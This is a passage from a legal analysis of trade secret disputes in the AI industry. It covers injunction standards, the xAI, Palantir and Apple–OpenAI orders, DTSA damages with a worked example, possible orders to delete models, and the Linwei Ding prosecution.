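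Outside experts may also fail to learn why evidence is missing. The court appointed a neutral firm to investigate AllRide's email, but the firm couldn't determine how much was gone or whether AllRide had chosen the deletion setting deliberately, partly because employees gave inconsistent answers.

For a trained model, experts would need to review the training logs. Complete logs show which data went into each run, in what proportions and with which settings, and the order of the runs. If Lab B's first trial already used Lab A's six unusual values, Lab B would need to explain where it got them. Copying is much less likely if the values emerged gradually from 140 trials. An expert can test whether the logs are complete by checking them against the data center's records of which chips were in use and when.

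Even complete training logs can't show why an engineer chose an experiment. If a recruit says "start with less web text," the team may avoid 200 trials, and its log will look the same as if it had guessed well. Experts who read the logs are therefore much more likely to catch an engineer who copied a table of settings than one who remembered the lesson behind it.

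## What a court can order while the case is pending

Federal trade secret cases that reach trial take about three years, and an AI company can train, sell and retire several models in that time. A former employer that waits for a verdict may find that a rival built on its secret long before. It can ask for an order before trial, but the judge then has to decide with only part of the evidence, and a mistaken order can put an innocent engineer out of work.

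A temporary restraining order (TRO) lasts for days or weeks. If the judge grants it without notice to the other side, it expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer period. Judges apply the same standard to a TRO as to a preliminary injunction, which lasts longer (*Juriesai Inc v. Vincent Sheu*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

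### The four-part test

The standard for a preliminary injunction comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). A plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the injunction is in the public interest. In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff that raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if the hardships tip sharply in its favor and it meets the other two requirements.

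To show that it is likely to win, a former employer needs evidence of at least one trade secret and of its misappropriation. Judges are more flexible about evidence at this stage than at trial and may rely on hearsay. A log of an engineer's downloads is often enough to support the claim against the engineer, but the claim against the new employer needs separate evidence.

The plaintiff also has to be specific about what it wants protected. Under Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, because a person who disobeys it can be punished for contempt of court. An engineer who is ordered only to "not use the plaintiff's trade secrets" can't tell which information is covered. So although the *Quintara* ruling lets a DTSA plaintiff start discovery without a precise list of its trade secrets, a plaintiff that wants an injunction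 needs that list early.

Irreparable harm means harm that money cannot repair. Publication of a secret is the clearest example, since no payment makes it secret again. It is less clear that private use by a single competitor qualifies. In *Faiveley Transport v. Wabtec* (2009), a case about subway brakes, the federal appeals court in New York refused to presume irreparable harm when a company wants only to profit from a secret, not to spread it, because damages will often be enough. An AI laboratory that uses a rival's training recipe inside its own data center fits that description. The rival would have to argue that it is losing its lead over competitors and that no expert could later put a dollar value on the loss.

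Delay weakens a claim of irreparable harm, because a company facing an emergency usually acts quickly. Apple wrote to OpenAI in February 2026 about former employees who had kept Apple's information, but did not ask for an injunction until August. A plaintiff can excuse a delay by showing that it knew too little to sue sooner.

The balance of hardships depends mostly on what the plaintiff asks for. An order not to use stolen files barely burdens an honest defendant, while an order to stop work on a product could ruin a startup. On the public interest, plaintiffs cite the value of protecting research and enforcing promises, while defendants cite competition and the freedom to change jobs. The plaintiff normally also has to post security to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong.

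### From preserving evidence to stopping a product

The table lists the usual orders, roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Order | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Nobody may delete relevant files or messages | Xuechen Li, formerly of xAI |
| Return files | The engineer hands back or deletes all copies | Joanna Cohen, formerly of Palantir |
| Do not use | The engineer and the new employer may not use or disclose the information | Kun Huang and AllRide |
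| Forensic inspection | An examiner copies and searches devices and accounts | Li |
| Expedited discovery | Witnesses and documents are due within days or weeks | OpenAI, in Apple's suit |
| Keep off a project | The engineer may work for the new employer, but not on a certain subject | Anthony Levandowski at Uber |
| Keep out of the job | The engineer may not work for the new employer for a time | William Redmond, formerly of PepsiCo |
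| Stop a product | The new employer halts development or sales | Judge Alsup refused a ban that would have had this effect on Uber |

In a forensic inspection, the examiner makes a complete copy of the device, called an image, which can include traces of deleted files. The examiner then searches the image for file names, keywords and hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so searching for one finds exact copies even if they have been renamed, but misses any copy in which even a single character has changed. Lawyers for the device's owner normally remove private and legally privileged material before the other side sees the results.

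Inspections are more intrusive when they include the new employer's systems, because a search for the plaintiff's files can expose that company's own secrets. A neutral examiner who reports only files that match the plaintiff's reduces that risk. Expedited discovery can also let a plaintiff learn about a rival's product plans before anyone has shown that the rival did anything wrong.

An order not to use a trade secret could take an AI company's main product off the market. The company can easily delete a copied file of training settings, but it cannot remove their effect from a model it has already trained with them. The judge then has to decide whether selling that model counts as further use of the secret, which the order would prohibit.

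### The DTSA's limit on job restrictions

Section 1836(b)(3)(A) of the DTSA lets a judge forbid actual or threatened misappropriation on reasonable terms. The order may not prevent someone from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation. The order also may not conflict with a state law against restraints on lawful work, such as California's. Congress added these limits because Dianne Feinstein, then a senator for California, and some of her colleagues worried that federal injunctions would override state protections for employees.

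Suppose an engineer who led reinforcement learning at one laboratory joins another to do the same work. If her old employer shows only that she knows its methods, a judge applying the DTSA can't restrict her work. If it also shows that she copied the methods to a private drive and lied about it, the judge could bar her from working on reinforcement learning until an examiner has removed them from the drive.

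The wording leaves open how far such conditions may go. A judge could let the engineer join the laboratory but forbid her to work on AI. That order would technically not prevent an employment relationship, but no AI laboratory would hire her on those terms. A condition that removes the purpose of the job seems hard to reconcile with the rule against preventing employment.

The DTSA's limits on injunctions apply only to claims brought under the DTSA. An employer can also sue under state trade secret law or for breach of contract, and outside California either claim may allow a broader injunction.

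### Inevitable disclosure: *PepsiCo* and *Whyte*

*PepsiCo v. Redmond*, which the federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 1995, is the leading case for keeping an employee out of a job because of what he knows. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business, which brought in more than $500 million a year. He knew the company's strategic plan, its operating plan for the coming year, its pricing and its plans for competing in particular markets. In November 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker, whose Gatorade and Snapple drinks competed with PepsiCo's. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete.

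PepsiCo did not show that Redmond had taken any documents. It argued that he could not help Quaker set prices and plan its marketing without using what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. Quaker replied that he had promised not to disclose anyone else's confidential information, and that he would be carrying out plans Quaker had already made. The trial judge kept him out of the job until May 1995, and the appeals court upheld the order under Illinois law. The appeals court reasoned that unless Redmond had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", he would rely on PepsiCo's secrets when he made decisions for Quaker.

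Redmond's conduct also counted against him. After accepting Quaker's written offer, he told PepsiCo that he had not yet decided. The trial judge concluded that PepsiCo could not trust him to protect its secrets, and the appeals court agreed that his lack of candor supported the order.

A California appeals court considered the same question in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Schlage and Kwikset were lock makers that competed for shelf space at Home Depot. Douglas Whyte, a Schlage sales executive, had helped negotiate Schlage's contract with Home Depot before he left for a similar job at Kwikset in 2000. Like Redmond, he had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. Schlage accused him of taking trade secrets, which he denied, and the trial judge refused an injunction.

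The appeal court accepted that some of Schlage's information, such as its prices and margins, could be secret. But it found enough evidence to support the trial judge's view that Whyte had not misused the information or threatened to. Schlage therefore had to argue that his new job would make disclosure inevitable, and the court rejected the doctrine of inevitable disclosure altogether. It reasoned that the doctrine would in effect create a non-compete agreement, and would impose it after the employee had lost any chance to bargain over the terms.

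California judges can still stop threatened misappropriation, but only with evidence of a threat. In *Central Valley General Hospital v. Smith* (2008), a California appeal court gave three examples, all involving a defendant who has the secrets: the defendant has misused some of them before, intends to misuse them, or wrongfully refuses to return them. Having the secrets and being able to misuse them is not enough.

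The best argument for *PepsiCo* is that a plaintiff can rarely prove what a former employee does with remembered information. By the time a rival's prices change, the plaintiff has already been harmed, and the rival can say that it worked out the prices for itself. The order was also short, and it covered much of the year that PepsiCo's plans were for. A plan for releasing an AI model loses its value at least as quickly as those plans did.

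The inevitable disclosure doctrine burdens people for having been good at a confidential job, even if they are honest. It would be especially hard on AI engineers, whose most useful knowledge is often what they remember of experiments at their last laboratory. California's rule lets people take new jobs even though some secrets will leak as a result. Redmond's evasiveness might have justified a strict order not to use or disclose PepsiCo's plans, but a federal judge could not keep him out of the job under the DTSA today.

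### The order against Xuechen Li

Judge Lin's order against Xuechen Li shows how much a court can demand in a TRO, even in California. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) has "Proposed" in its title because she signed a modified version of a proposed order on September 2, 2025, instead of writing her own. She gave her reasons aloud at the hearing. xAI had based its motion on Li's confidentiality agreement, and the order used that agreement's definition of confidential information, so xAI had to give Li a copy of the agreement.

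Li had three business days to carry out the first set of terms:

- He had to give up control of his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that an examiner could find and remove xAI's information. He could buy new devices and open new accounts, but could not move anything to them from the old ones.
- He had to return any papers and notes through xAI's lawyers.
- He had to list in writing every place where he had stored or opened xAI's information.
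- He had to hand over his passwords, leave them unchanged during the 14 days, and help recover any he had forgotten.

The second set took effect at once. Li could not log into the old devices and accounts except to provide access. He could not possess, use, copy or disclose xAI's confidential information, or breach his agreement in any other way. Four paragraphs barred him from deleting or altering documents, devices, emails and messages. The ban on deletion did not apply to the examiner, whose job included removing xAI's files.

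The next two terms applied until xAI confirmed that all its information in Li's possession was gone. He could have no role relating to generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, and he could not communicate about generative AI with any competitor's staff, suppliers, consultants or customers. Read literally, the second term barred him from discussing generative AI with anyone who subscribed to ChatGPT, since subscribers are OpenAI's customers.

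Judge Lin granted expedited discovery. Li had seven days to answer xAI's written questions under oath and produce documents, and ten days to sit for a deposition, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial.

The judge limited the order to devices and accounts that he had created or used since he joined xAI, and she let him withhold messages with his lawyers. If he refused any of the searches or questions on the ground that they might incriminate him, he had to identify which ones by the next day. Both sides would then file arguments by September 8. The order would expire on the evening of October 7 unless she extended it or the parties agreed to.

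#### Was the job ban justified?

The job ban rested on xAI's allegation that Li had copied its source code, not only on what he knew. It would end once the files were gone, even though he would remember as much as before, so Judge Lin could treat it as a way to recover files rather than as a non-compete.

The ban's scope is harder to defend. Li was an AI researcher, so a ban on generative AI work at every competitor covered nearly every job he was likely to want. The ban also ended only when xAI, the company he was leaving, confirmed the deletion. A neutral examiner's certificate would have been a fairer condition. If Li relied on his right against self-incrimination to keep his devices, nobody could confirm the deletion, so using that right could prolong the ban.

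Li, who denies wrongdoing, lost his offer from OpenAI because of the order, and that loss weakened xAI's later claim against the company. The dispute over self-incrimination continued past the original deadlines. Judge Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI, but the dismissal did not decide xAI's claims against Li.

### Palantir's former engineers at Percepta

Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software, asked for even broader job restrictions in New York and got much less. Its suit concerned three former employees who had joined Percepta, a startup that helps other companies adopt AI. Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* of February 2026 treated the request as a contract dispute. Palantir relied on its employment agreements and on a claim that one defendant had caused another to break her agreement, so the DTSA's limit on job restrictions did not arise.

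Hirsh Jain left Palantir in August 2024 to run the startup and recruited Radha Jain, an engineer. In one exchange about hiring, Radha Jain wrote that she was "down to pillage the best devs" at Palantir. They later recruited Joanna Cohen, who worked with healthcare customers. Around the time she resigned in February 2025, Cohen sent Palantir documents to her phone, deleted them from her laptop and photographed other material on her screen. Over three days she viewed 62 documents in a store of confidential sales material, more than in the previous four months combined.

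Palantir sued in October 2025. Days later, Radha Jain and Cohen agreed to a TRO. They promised to return Palantir's property, have their devices copied, and do no work for Percepta until the judge ruled on the preliminary injunction. In February he decided each restriction separately:

| Restriction Palantir wanted | Defendant | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of Percepta under a one-year non-compete | Radha Jain, Cohen | Refused |
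| Stay out of Percepta, although he had no non-compete | Hirsh Jain | Refused |
| Take no part in Percepta's hiring | Hirsh Jain, Radha Jain | Refused |
| Do not recruit Palantir employees | Hirsh Jain, Radha Jain | Granted, for 12 and 24 months from November 3, 2025 |
| Do not do business with Palantir's customers | Cohen | Refused |
| Do not use or disclose confidential information | Cohen | Granted |

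New York enforces reasonable non-competes, and Judge Oetken did not object to Palantir's lasting a year or applying worldwide. It failed because it barred work for any business "similar" to Palantir, which has customers in so many industries that its own witness could not name an industry without one. When Oetken asked which jobs the two women could take at Percepta, Palantir suggested janitor and chief operating officer. A large AI laboratory that sells a general-purpose model to everyone would have the same trouble defining its competitors narrowly.

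The customer restriction also failed because it was too broad. It covered customers Cohen had never served and companies that had only asked about Palantir's products.

#### Evidence of a threat

The defendants argued that Palantir was really relying on inevitable disclosure. New York courts accept that doctrine only where the new job is nearly identical to the old one and the employee could not do it without the secrets. Oetken thought Palantir would struggle to meet that test, but ruled that it did not have to, because a former employee who has already disregarded her obligations may do so again, and that risk can amount to irreparable harm. There was no evidence that Percepta had any Palantir material, but Cohen could not explain why she had sent herself those documents.

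A California judge could reason similarly about Cohen, since her own conduct was evidence of a threat. The recruiting ban would be much harder to obtain in California, because courts there have refused to enforce similar promises not to recruit.

Cohen argued that she had already returned everything under the TRO, so an injunction would be pointless. The judge disagreed, because the parties had exchanged only limited evidence and further copies might turn up. He also excused Palantir's delay in suing. The company had received an alert about Cohen's downloads in February 2025, but it had only a vague idea of what Percepta did until the startup launched publicly that October.

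Law360's *Palantir Technologies, Inc. v. Jain et al* reported in a February headline that the engineers could return to work for their new employer. They had agreed to a temporary restraining order (TRO) that kept them from those jobs for more than three months, and the judge then refused to bar them from working there. Agreeing to a TRO can spare a defendant an early dispute on poor evidence, but a long one gives the old employer some of the relief that the judge might refuse at the hearing.

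### Apple's motion against OpenAI

Apple's request was narrower than Palantir's in one respect. On August 3, 2026, Apple asked Judge Davila to bar OpenAI, Liu and Tan from accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing its confidential information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). It also asked to inspect devices and recover its information. The reported terms would not remove anyone from their job or stop OpenAI's hardware program.

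Before filing, Apple had offered to hold off if OpenAI met five conditions, as 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit* reported. By Apple's account, OpenAI accepted three of them:

- It would not access or use Apple's confidential information.
- It would halt any use or disclosure already under way.
- It would preserve all evidence.

Apple and OpenAI could not agree on Apple's other two requests, which were forensic inspection of devices, email, cloud storage and workplace chat, and a search of OpenAI's systems for Apple's information. OpenAI says it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets, so the dispute was about whether Apple could check that claim, not whether OpenAI may use the secrets.

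Apple also accused at least 11 more former employees of keeping or using its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. The number supports a broader inspection, but the accusation doesn't distinguish employees who used the information from those who only kept it.

#### Expedited discovery

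In a separate motion, Apple asked for answers to its written requests within 30 days and testimony from an OpenAI representative within 50. It also asked to question Liu, Tan, Yu-Ting Peng and an unnamed fourth employee. OpenAI objected that ordinary discovery was about to begin, that the requests were too broad, and that Apple wanted an "improper peek" at OpenAI's product plans, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple renews push for expedited discovery in OpenAI trade secret misappropriation lawsuit*. OpenAI accepted that Apple could question the witnesses, but only once each. Apple replied that it might then wait "months or years", and limited its document requests to material from August 2023 onward.

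Apple needed early answers to stop a secret from reaching a product, but a request for everything since August 2023 looks more like preparing for trial than gathering evidence for an injunction. On August 31, Apple also accused OpenAI of destroying evidence, Axios reported.

On October 13, Judge Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster schedule and called Apple's concerns about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. Apple also got testimony from OpenAI employees, but not everything it had asked for, according to AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026). OpenAI has good reason to take the judge's remark about evidence seriously, because he struck out AllRide's defenses over deleted email. The remark was not, however, a finding that OpenAI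 had destroyed anything.

#### The hearing of October 14

At the hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar Apple's former employees at OpenAI from using its proprietary information. He was less receptive to an inspection of every device and repository that held Apple's secrets, which he called a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, answered that the inspection would cover only a small number of employees, because OpenAI had only a few wrongdoers, not 400.

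OpenAI then offered not to use the disputed information while the case continues, which AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) describes as an attempt to limit the damage. It also agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices, as Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. These may be the 11 employees Apple added in August plus Liu, Tan and Peng, though the matching total could be a coincidence.

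OpenAI's promise not to use the information adds little to what, by Apple's account, it had already accepted in the summer. The device images are more useful because they preserve what was on the devices even if someone later deletes it, and they move OpenAI toward the inspection it had resisted. But collecting the images does not by itself give Apple access to their contents, and files on OpenAI's shared systems may not be on any of the 14 employees' devices.

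#### Whether a promise is enough

As of early December 2026, there was no confirmation that Davila had issued the injunction. OpenAI can argue that its promise makes one unnecessary. Apple can reply that an order would not burden OpenAI if it has no use for Apple's secrets. Apple's argument is better on the balance of hardships, but Apple must still show that irreparable harm is likely despite the promise.

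A company that breaks an injunction risks punishment for contempt, but one that breaks a promise runs that risk only if the judge has made the promise part of an order. An injunction would also mean that the judge had found Apple's claims strong enough to justify one, which would be unwelcome for OpenAI as it prepares to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI could appeal an injunction immediately.

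A defendant's change of plan may not prevent an injunction. In iyO's trademark suit, OpenAI said it would not use the name "io" for its hardware, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California still granted a preliminary injunction in April 2026, ten months after a temporary restraining order. Apple's suit is before a different judge, and the use of confidential information is much harder to police than a product name, which is public, because Apple cannot see what OpenAI's engineers consult when they design a device.

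## Damages, permanent injunctions and criminal penalties

Most trade secret suits settle, and the amount depends partly on what a jury could have awarded. That award could be very large in an AI case, because some courts let the plaintiff claim the development costs that the defendant saved by using a stolen method. A judge can also restrict use of the secret after the verdict, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges whether or not the owner sues.

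### How the DTSA measures damages

Under the U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings*, a court can calculate compensatory damages in either of two ways:

- Loss and gain: the plaintiff recovers its actual loss, such as profits on sales it would have made, plus any unjust enrichment that the loss figure does not already cover. Unjust enrichment is what the defendant gained from the secret, including costs it avoided.
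- Reasonable royalty: the defendant pays roughly what a license to use the secret would have cost. The plaintiff gets this sum instead of its loss and the defendant's gain, not on top of them.

If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court may add exemplary damages of up to twice the compensatory damages. A defendant can therefore owe at most three times the compensatory damages, plus legal fees. CUTSA has the same cap, but it allows a royalty only if the plaintiff can prove neither a loss nor unjust enrichment.

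Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers. The DTSA lets a court make the loser pay the winner's lawyers if the misappropriation was willful and malicious, or if the plaintiff brought its claim in bad faith, as OpenAI accuses xAI of doing.

An employer cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees under the DTSA from an employee it failed to notify of the whistleblower protection in section 1833(b) of the same title. That section protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Employers must describe this protection in any agreement with an employee about confidential information, or refer in the agreement to a policy that explains it. The rule also protects contractors, but it applies only to agreements signed or updated after the DTSA took effect in May 2016. Failing to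 give notice matters little if the real target is a rival laboratory, because it does not limit what the new employer may have to pay.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, Lab A needed 300 trial runs to find its training recipe, and Lab B hired one of Lab A's engineers. If a jury decides that Lab B used the recipe, Lab B's avoided costs come to $120 million. Lab B ran only 70 trials of its own, so the recipe spared it 230, which would have cost $92 million at $400,000 each. It also saved six months of work by a research team that costs $56 million a year, or another $28 million.

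Lab B also released its model six months early and earned $90 million from it in those months, before development costs. Of that, $40 million came from customers who would otherwise have bought from Lab A, which would have made the same profit on them. Newer models would have replaced Lab B's on the same date either way, so the early sales added to its total sales instead of replacing later ones.

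| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lab A's lost profits | $40 million |
| Lab B's early profits from other customers | $50 million |
| Development costs that Lab B avoided | $120 million |
| Compensatory damages | $210 million |
| Exemplary damages, at most | $420 million |
| Maximum award before legal fees | $630 million |

Lab A could ask for a royalty instead. Experts usually estimate one by imagining a negotiation just before the defendant began using the secret. The two labs would have agreed only to a royalty between the $40 million Lab A stood to lose and the $210 million Lab B stood to gain. If the jury chose $100 million, the maximum award would be $300 million.

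Double counting is easy to miss. If Lab A's expert added its lost profits ($40 million), all of Lab B's early profits ($90 million), the avoided costs ($120 million) and the royalty ($100 million), the total would be $350 million. That total would be $140 million too high, because it counts the profit on the shared customers twice and charges Lab B twice for the same use. Exemplary damages could triple the excess to $420 million.

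Another overlap would arise if Lab A claimed everything that Lab B's model ever earned, say $300 million, as well as the $120 million in avoided costs. To claim all the profits, Lab A has to argue that Lab B would have had no model without the recipe. That contradicts the argument it needs for avoided costs, which is that Lab B would otherwise have paid to find a recipe of its own.

Lab B's best response would be to dispute the figure of 230 runs. The avoided cost is what Lab B would have spent, which may be much less than what Lab A spent. If new papers had cut the search to 100 trials, Lab B would have saved only 30 runs, worth $12 million.

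### The split over avoided development costs

Avoided costs make up more than half of the compensatory damages in the example, and federal appeals courts disagree about when a plaintiff may claim them.

In *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services*, Tata's staff were helping the hospital group Kaiser Permanente with Epic's hospital records software. They downloaded thousands of documents from Epic's customer website, where one of them had registered as a Kaiser employee. Tata used some of this information to compare Epic's product with its own. A jury awarded $140 million for the comparison, $100 million for other uses and $700 million in punitive damages. The trial judge struck out the $100 million as speculative and cut the punitive damages to $280 million.

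In 2020 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the $140 million in compensatory damages. Tata had not taken customers from Epic, but the court held that a jury could find that the information gave Tata a head start, and could value that head start by the research and development costs Tata avoided. The court also limited punitive damages to $140 million on constitutional grounds, although the governing Wisconsin law allowed twice the compensatory sum. Lab A might therefore not collect the full $630 million, even if the defendant acted maliciously.

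The same court's decision in *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024) gives *Epic* only indirect support. Three engineers had left Motorola for Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, taking thousands of technical documents. A jury awarded $764.6 million in total. Motorola had claimed both Hytera's profits and $73.6 million in avoided research costs, the overlap described above, and the trial judge removed the avoided costs. The Seventh Circuit upheld $135.8 million in compensatory damages and $271.6 million in exemplary damages under the DTSA. Its most important ruling on those sums was that Motorola could claim profits from sales worldwide because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. An AI company that trains its models abroad but markets them in the United States could face the same exposure.

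The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, took a narrower view in *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023). TriZetto made software for health insurers. Syntel, a former subcontractor, used TriZetto's secrets to compete for work servicing that software. The jury awarded about $285 million in avoided development costs, although TriZetto had lost only about $8.5 million in profits. The Second Circuit threw out the $285 million, reasoning that paying TriZetto the full cost of developing its software would go beyond compensating it. TriZetto still had its secrets, which had lost no value beyond the lost sales, and an injunction barred Syntel from using them again. The court did not rule out such awards in other circumstances.

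*Epic* fits the wording of the DTSA better. The statute covers "any unjust enrichment caused by the misappropriation" and does not require that the secret lose value. In the same 2016 law, Congress also counted avoided research costs as part of a secret's value when it set the maximum criminal fine for companies. Supporters of *Syntel* can answer that Congress mentioned those costs there but left them out of the civil provision. Their better argument is that it is unfair to make a defendant pay full price for a secret it has stopped using and kept no benefit from.

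A judge who followed *Syntel* might remove the $120 million in avoided costs from Lab A's award, which would reduce the maximum from $630 million to $270 million. The difference would be greater if Lab A sued before Lab B had sold anything. Lab A would then have lost no profits and Lab B would have earned none, so avoided costs would make up almost the whole claim. A plaintiff that acts quickly and wins an injunction could therefore recover much less money than one that waits.

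But unlike Syntel, Lab B would keep most of the benefit after an injunction against using the secrets, because it could delete the recipe and still sell the model it trained with it. Lab A could therefore reasonably argue that it should recover avoided costs even under *Syntel*. Neither court's rulings bind the Ninth Circuit.

### Permanent injunctions and the head start

A judge grants a permanent injunction after deciding the case, and it often has an end date. Under CUTSA, an injunction ends when the information stops being a trade secret, though the judge may extend it for a reasonable time to remove any commercial advantage the defendant got from the misappropriation. The two-year ban in *Winston* served the same purpose.

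A judge can apply the same reasoning to a product. In *Lamb-Weston v. McCain Foods* (1991), the secret was a blade for cutting potatoes into spirals. The Ninth Circuit upheld an eight-month worldwide ban on McCain's curly fries as well as the blade. The ban was meant to cancel McCain's head start, so its length depended on how long McCain would have needed to develop its own blade.

AI companies may find this remedy less useful, because a six-month lead like Lab B's will usually end long before trial. A product ban to cancel the head start would make little sense once competitors had caught up, and it would penalize Lab B twice if Lab B had already paid damages for those six months. The judge could still forbid Lab B to use the recipe for as long as it stays secret.

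The DTSA lets a judge allow continued use in return for a reasonable royalty when exceptional circumstances make an injunction unfair. The royalty can last no longer than the judge could have banned the use. In Motorola's case, the trial court refused a permanent injunction and ordered Hytera to pay a royalty on continuing sales. Hytera didn't pay on time, and in 2024 the Seventh Circuit told the trial court to reconsider the injunction.

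### Could a court order a model withdrawn, retrained or deleted?

The DTSA lets a judge require "affirmative actions" to protect a trade secret but does not mention destroying a product. A copyright provision on breaking digital locks expressly allows a judge to order "the remedial modification or the destruction" of a product involved in the violation. A defendant could therefore argue that Congress did not intend destruction as a trade secret remedy. That argument is not conclusive, because judges routinely order people to delete stolen files under the DTSA's general wording.

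None of the main suits against AI and self-driving companies has produced an order to delete a trained model. *xAI v. OpenAI* ended before the judge had to consider remedies, and the Waymo, WeRide and Valeo suits settled. Apple's requests concern hardware. Autodesk got its competitor's drawing program off the market through an agreement.

What a judge could justify probably depends on how the model relates to the secret:

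- Copied weights: the file is itself the secret, so an order to delete it would be like an order to return any other stolen document.
- Secret training data: the model may repeat passages from the data to its users. The judge could order the company to withdraw the model until it had filtered those passages out, or to retrain it without the data if filtering failed.
- A secret training recipe: nobody can read the recipe from the finished weights, so deleting the model would not protect its secrecy. Deletion would only remove the advantage, and damages or a temporary ban on sales could do that with less waste.

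*Lamb-Weston* is the closest trade secret precedent for ordering a company to withdraw a model trained with a stolen training recipe. The Ninth Circuit let the ban cover McCain's fries as well as the blade used to cut them, even though the fries did not reveal how to make the blade. But the ban lasted only eight months, and McCain did not have to dismantle its business. By contrast, retraining a large model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The company may also have used the old model to train newer ones, and the judge would have to decide whether the order covered those too.

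The nearest precedent for making a company delete its models comes from consumer protection cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2021 Everalbum settled FTC allegations that it had misled users of its photo app about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The settlement required it to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW settled government allegations that its app had collected data from children without their parents' permission, and agreed to delete algorithms built with that data.

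These FTC orders show that a company can comply with an instruction to delete a model, but they are weak authority for a trade secret plaintiff. The FTC acts for the public, under laws on unfair and deceptive practices and children's privacy. The companies also agreed to the orders, so no judge had to rule on whether deletion went too far. A laboratory suing a rival would have to show that deletion prevents further misuse of its secret, and that money or a temporary ban would not be enough. That seems achievable for copied weights but very difficult for a training recipe.

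### *United States v. Linwei Ding*

Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and helped develop its data centers for training AI. From the spring of 2022, he copied material from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the documents covered Google's AI chips, its custom networking cards, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

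While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and by May 2023 he had founded another, Zhisuan, according to the Justice Department. He downloaded the files to his own laptop that December, shortly before he left Google.

Prosecutors charged the former Google engineer in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025. They eventually brought seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets. Theft requires that the defendant intend to benefit someone other than the owner, and intend or know that the offense will injure the owner. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intend or know that the offense will benefit a foreign government or a body connected with it. Each theft count carried a maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and each espionage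 count carried a maximum of 15 years and $5 million, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Ding's lawyer stressed at trial that Ding had done nothing with the files, telling the jury that he had apparently spent months intending to do things "that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). On January 29, 2026, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts after deliberating for three hours, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported.

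On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria left the theft convictions in place but threw out the espionage convictions, mainly because of timing. Ding had finished uploading the files by spring 2023, and the evidence of his plans to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors pointed to the December download, but Chhabria told them at a hearing that they had not presented it to the jury as a theft. He found that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", which did not prove an intent to benefit it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

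Before sentencing, the defense asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reported that the defense cited Chhabria's earlier finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported that on September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The prison term was shorter than Levandowski's 18 months. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000.

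According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, Ding has appealed his conviction. The Justice Department has also appealed, seeking to reinstate the espionage convictions.

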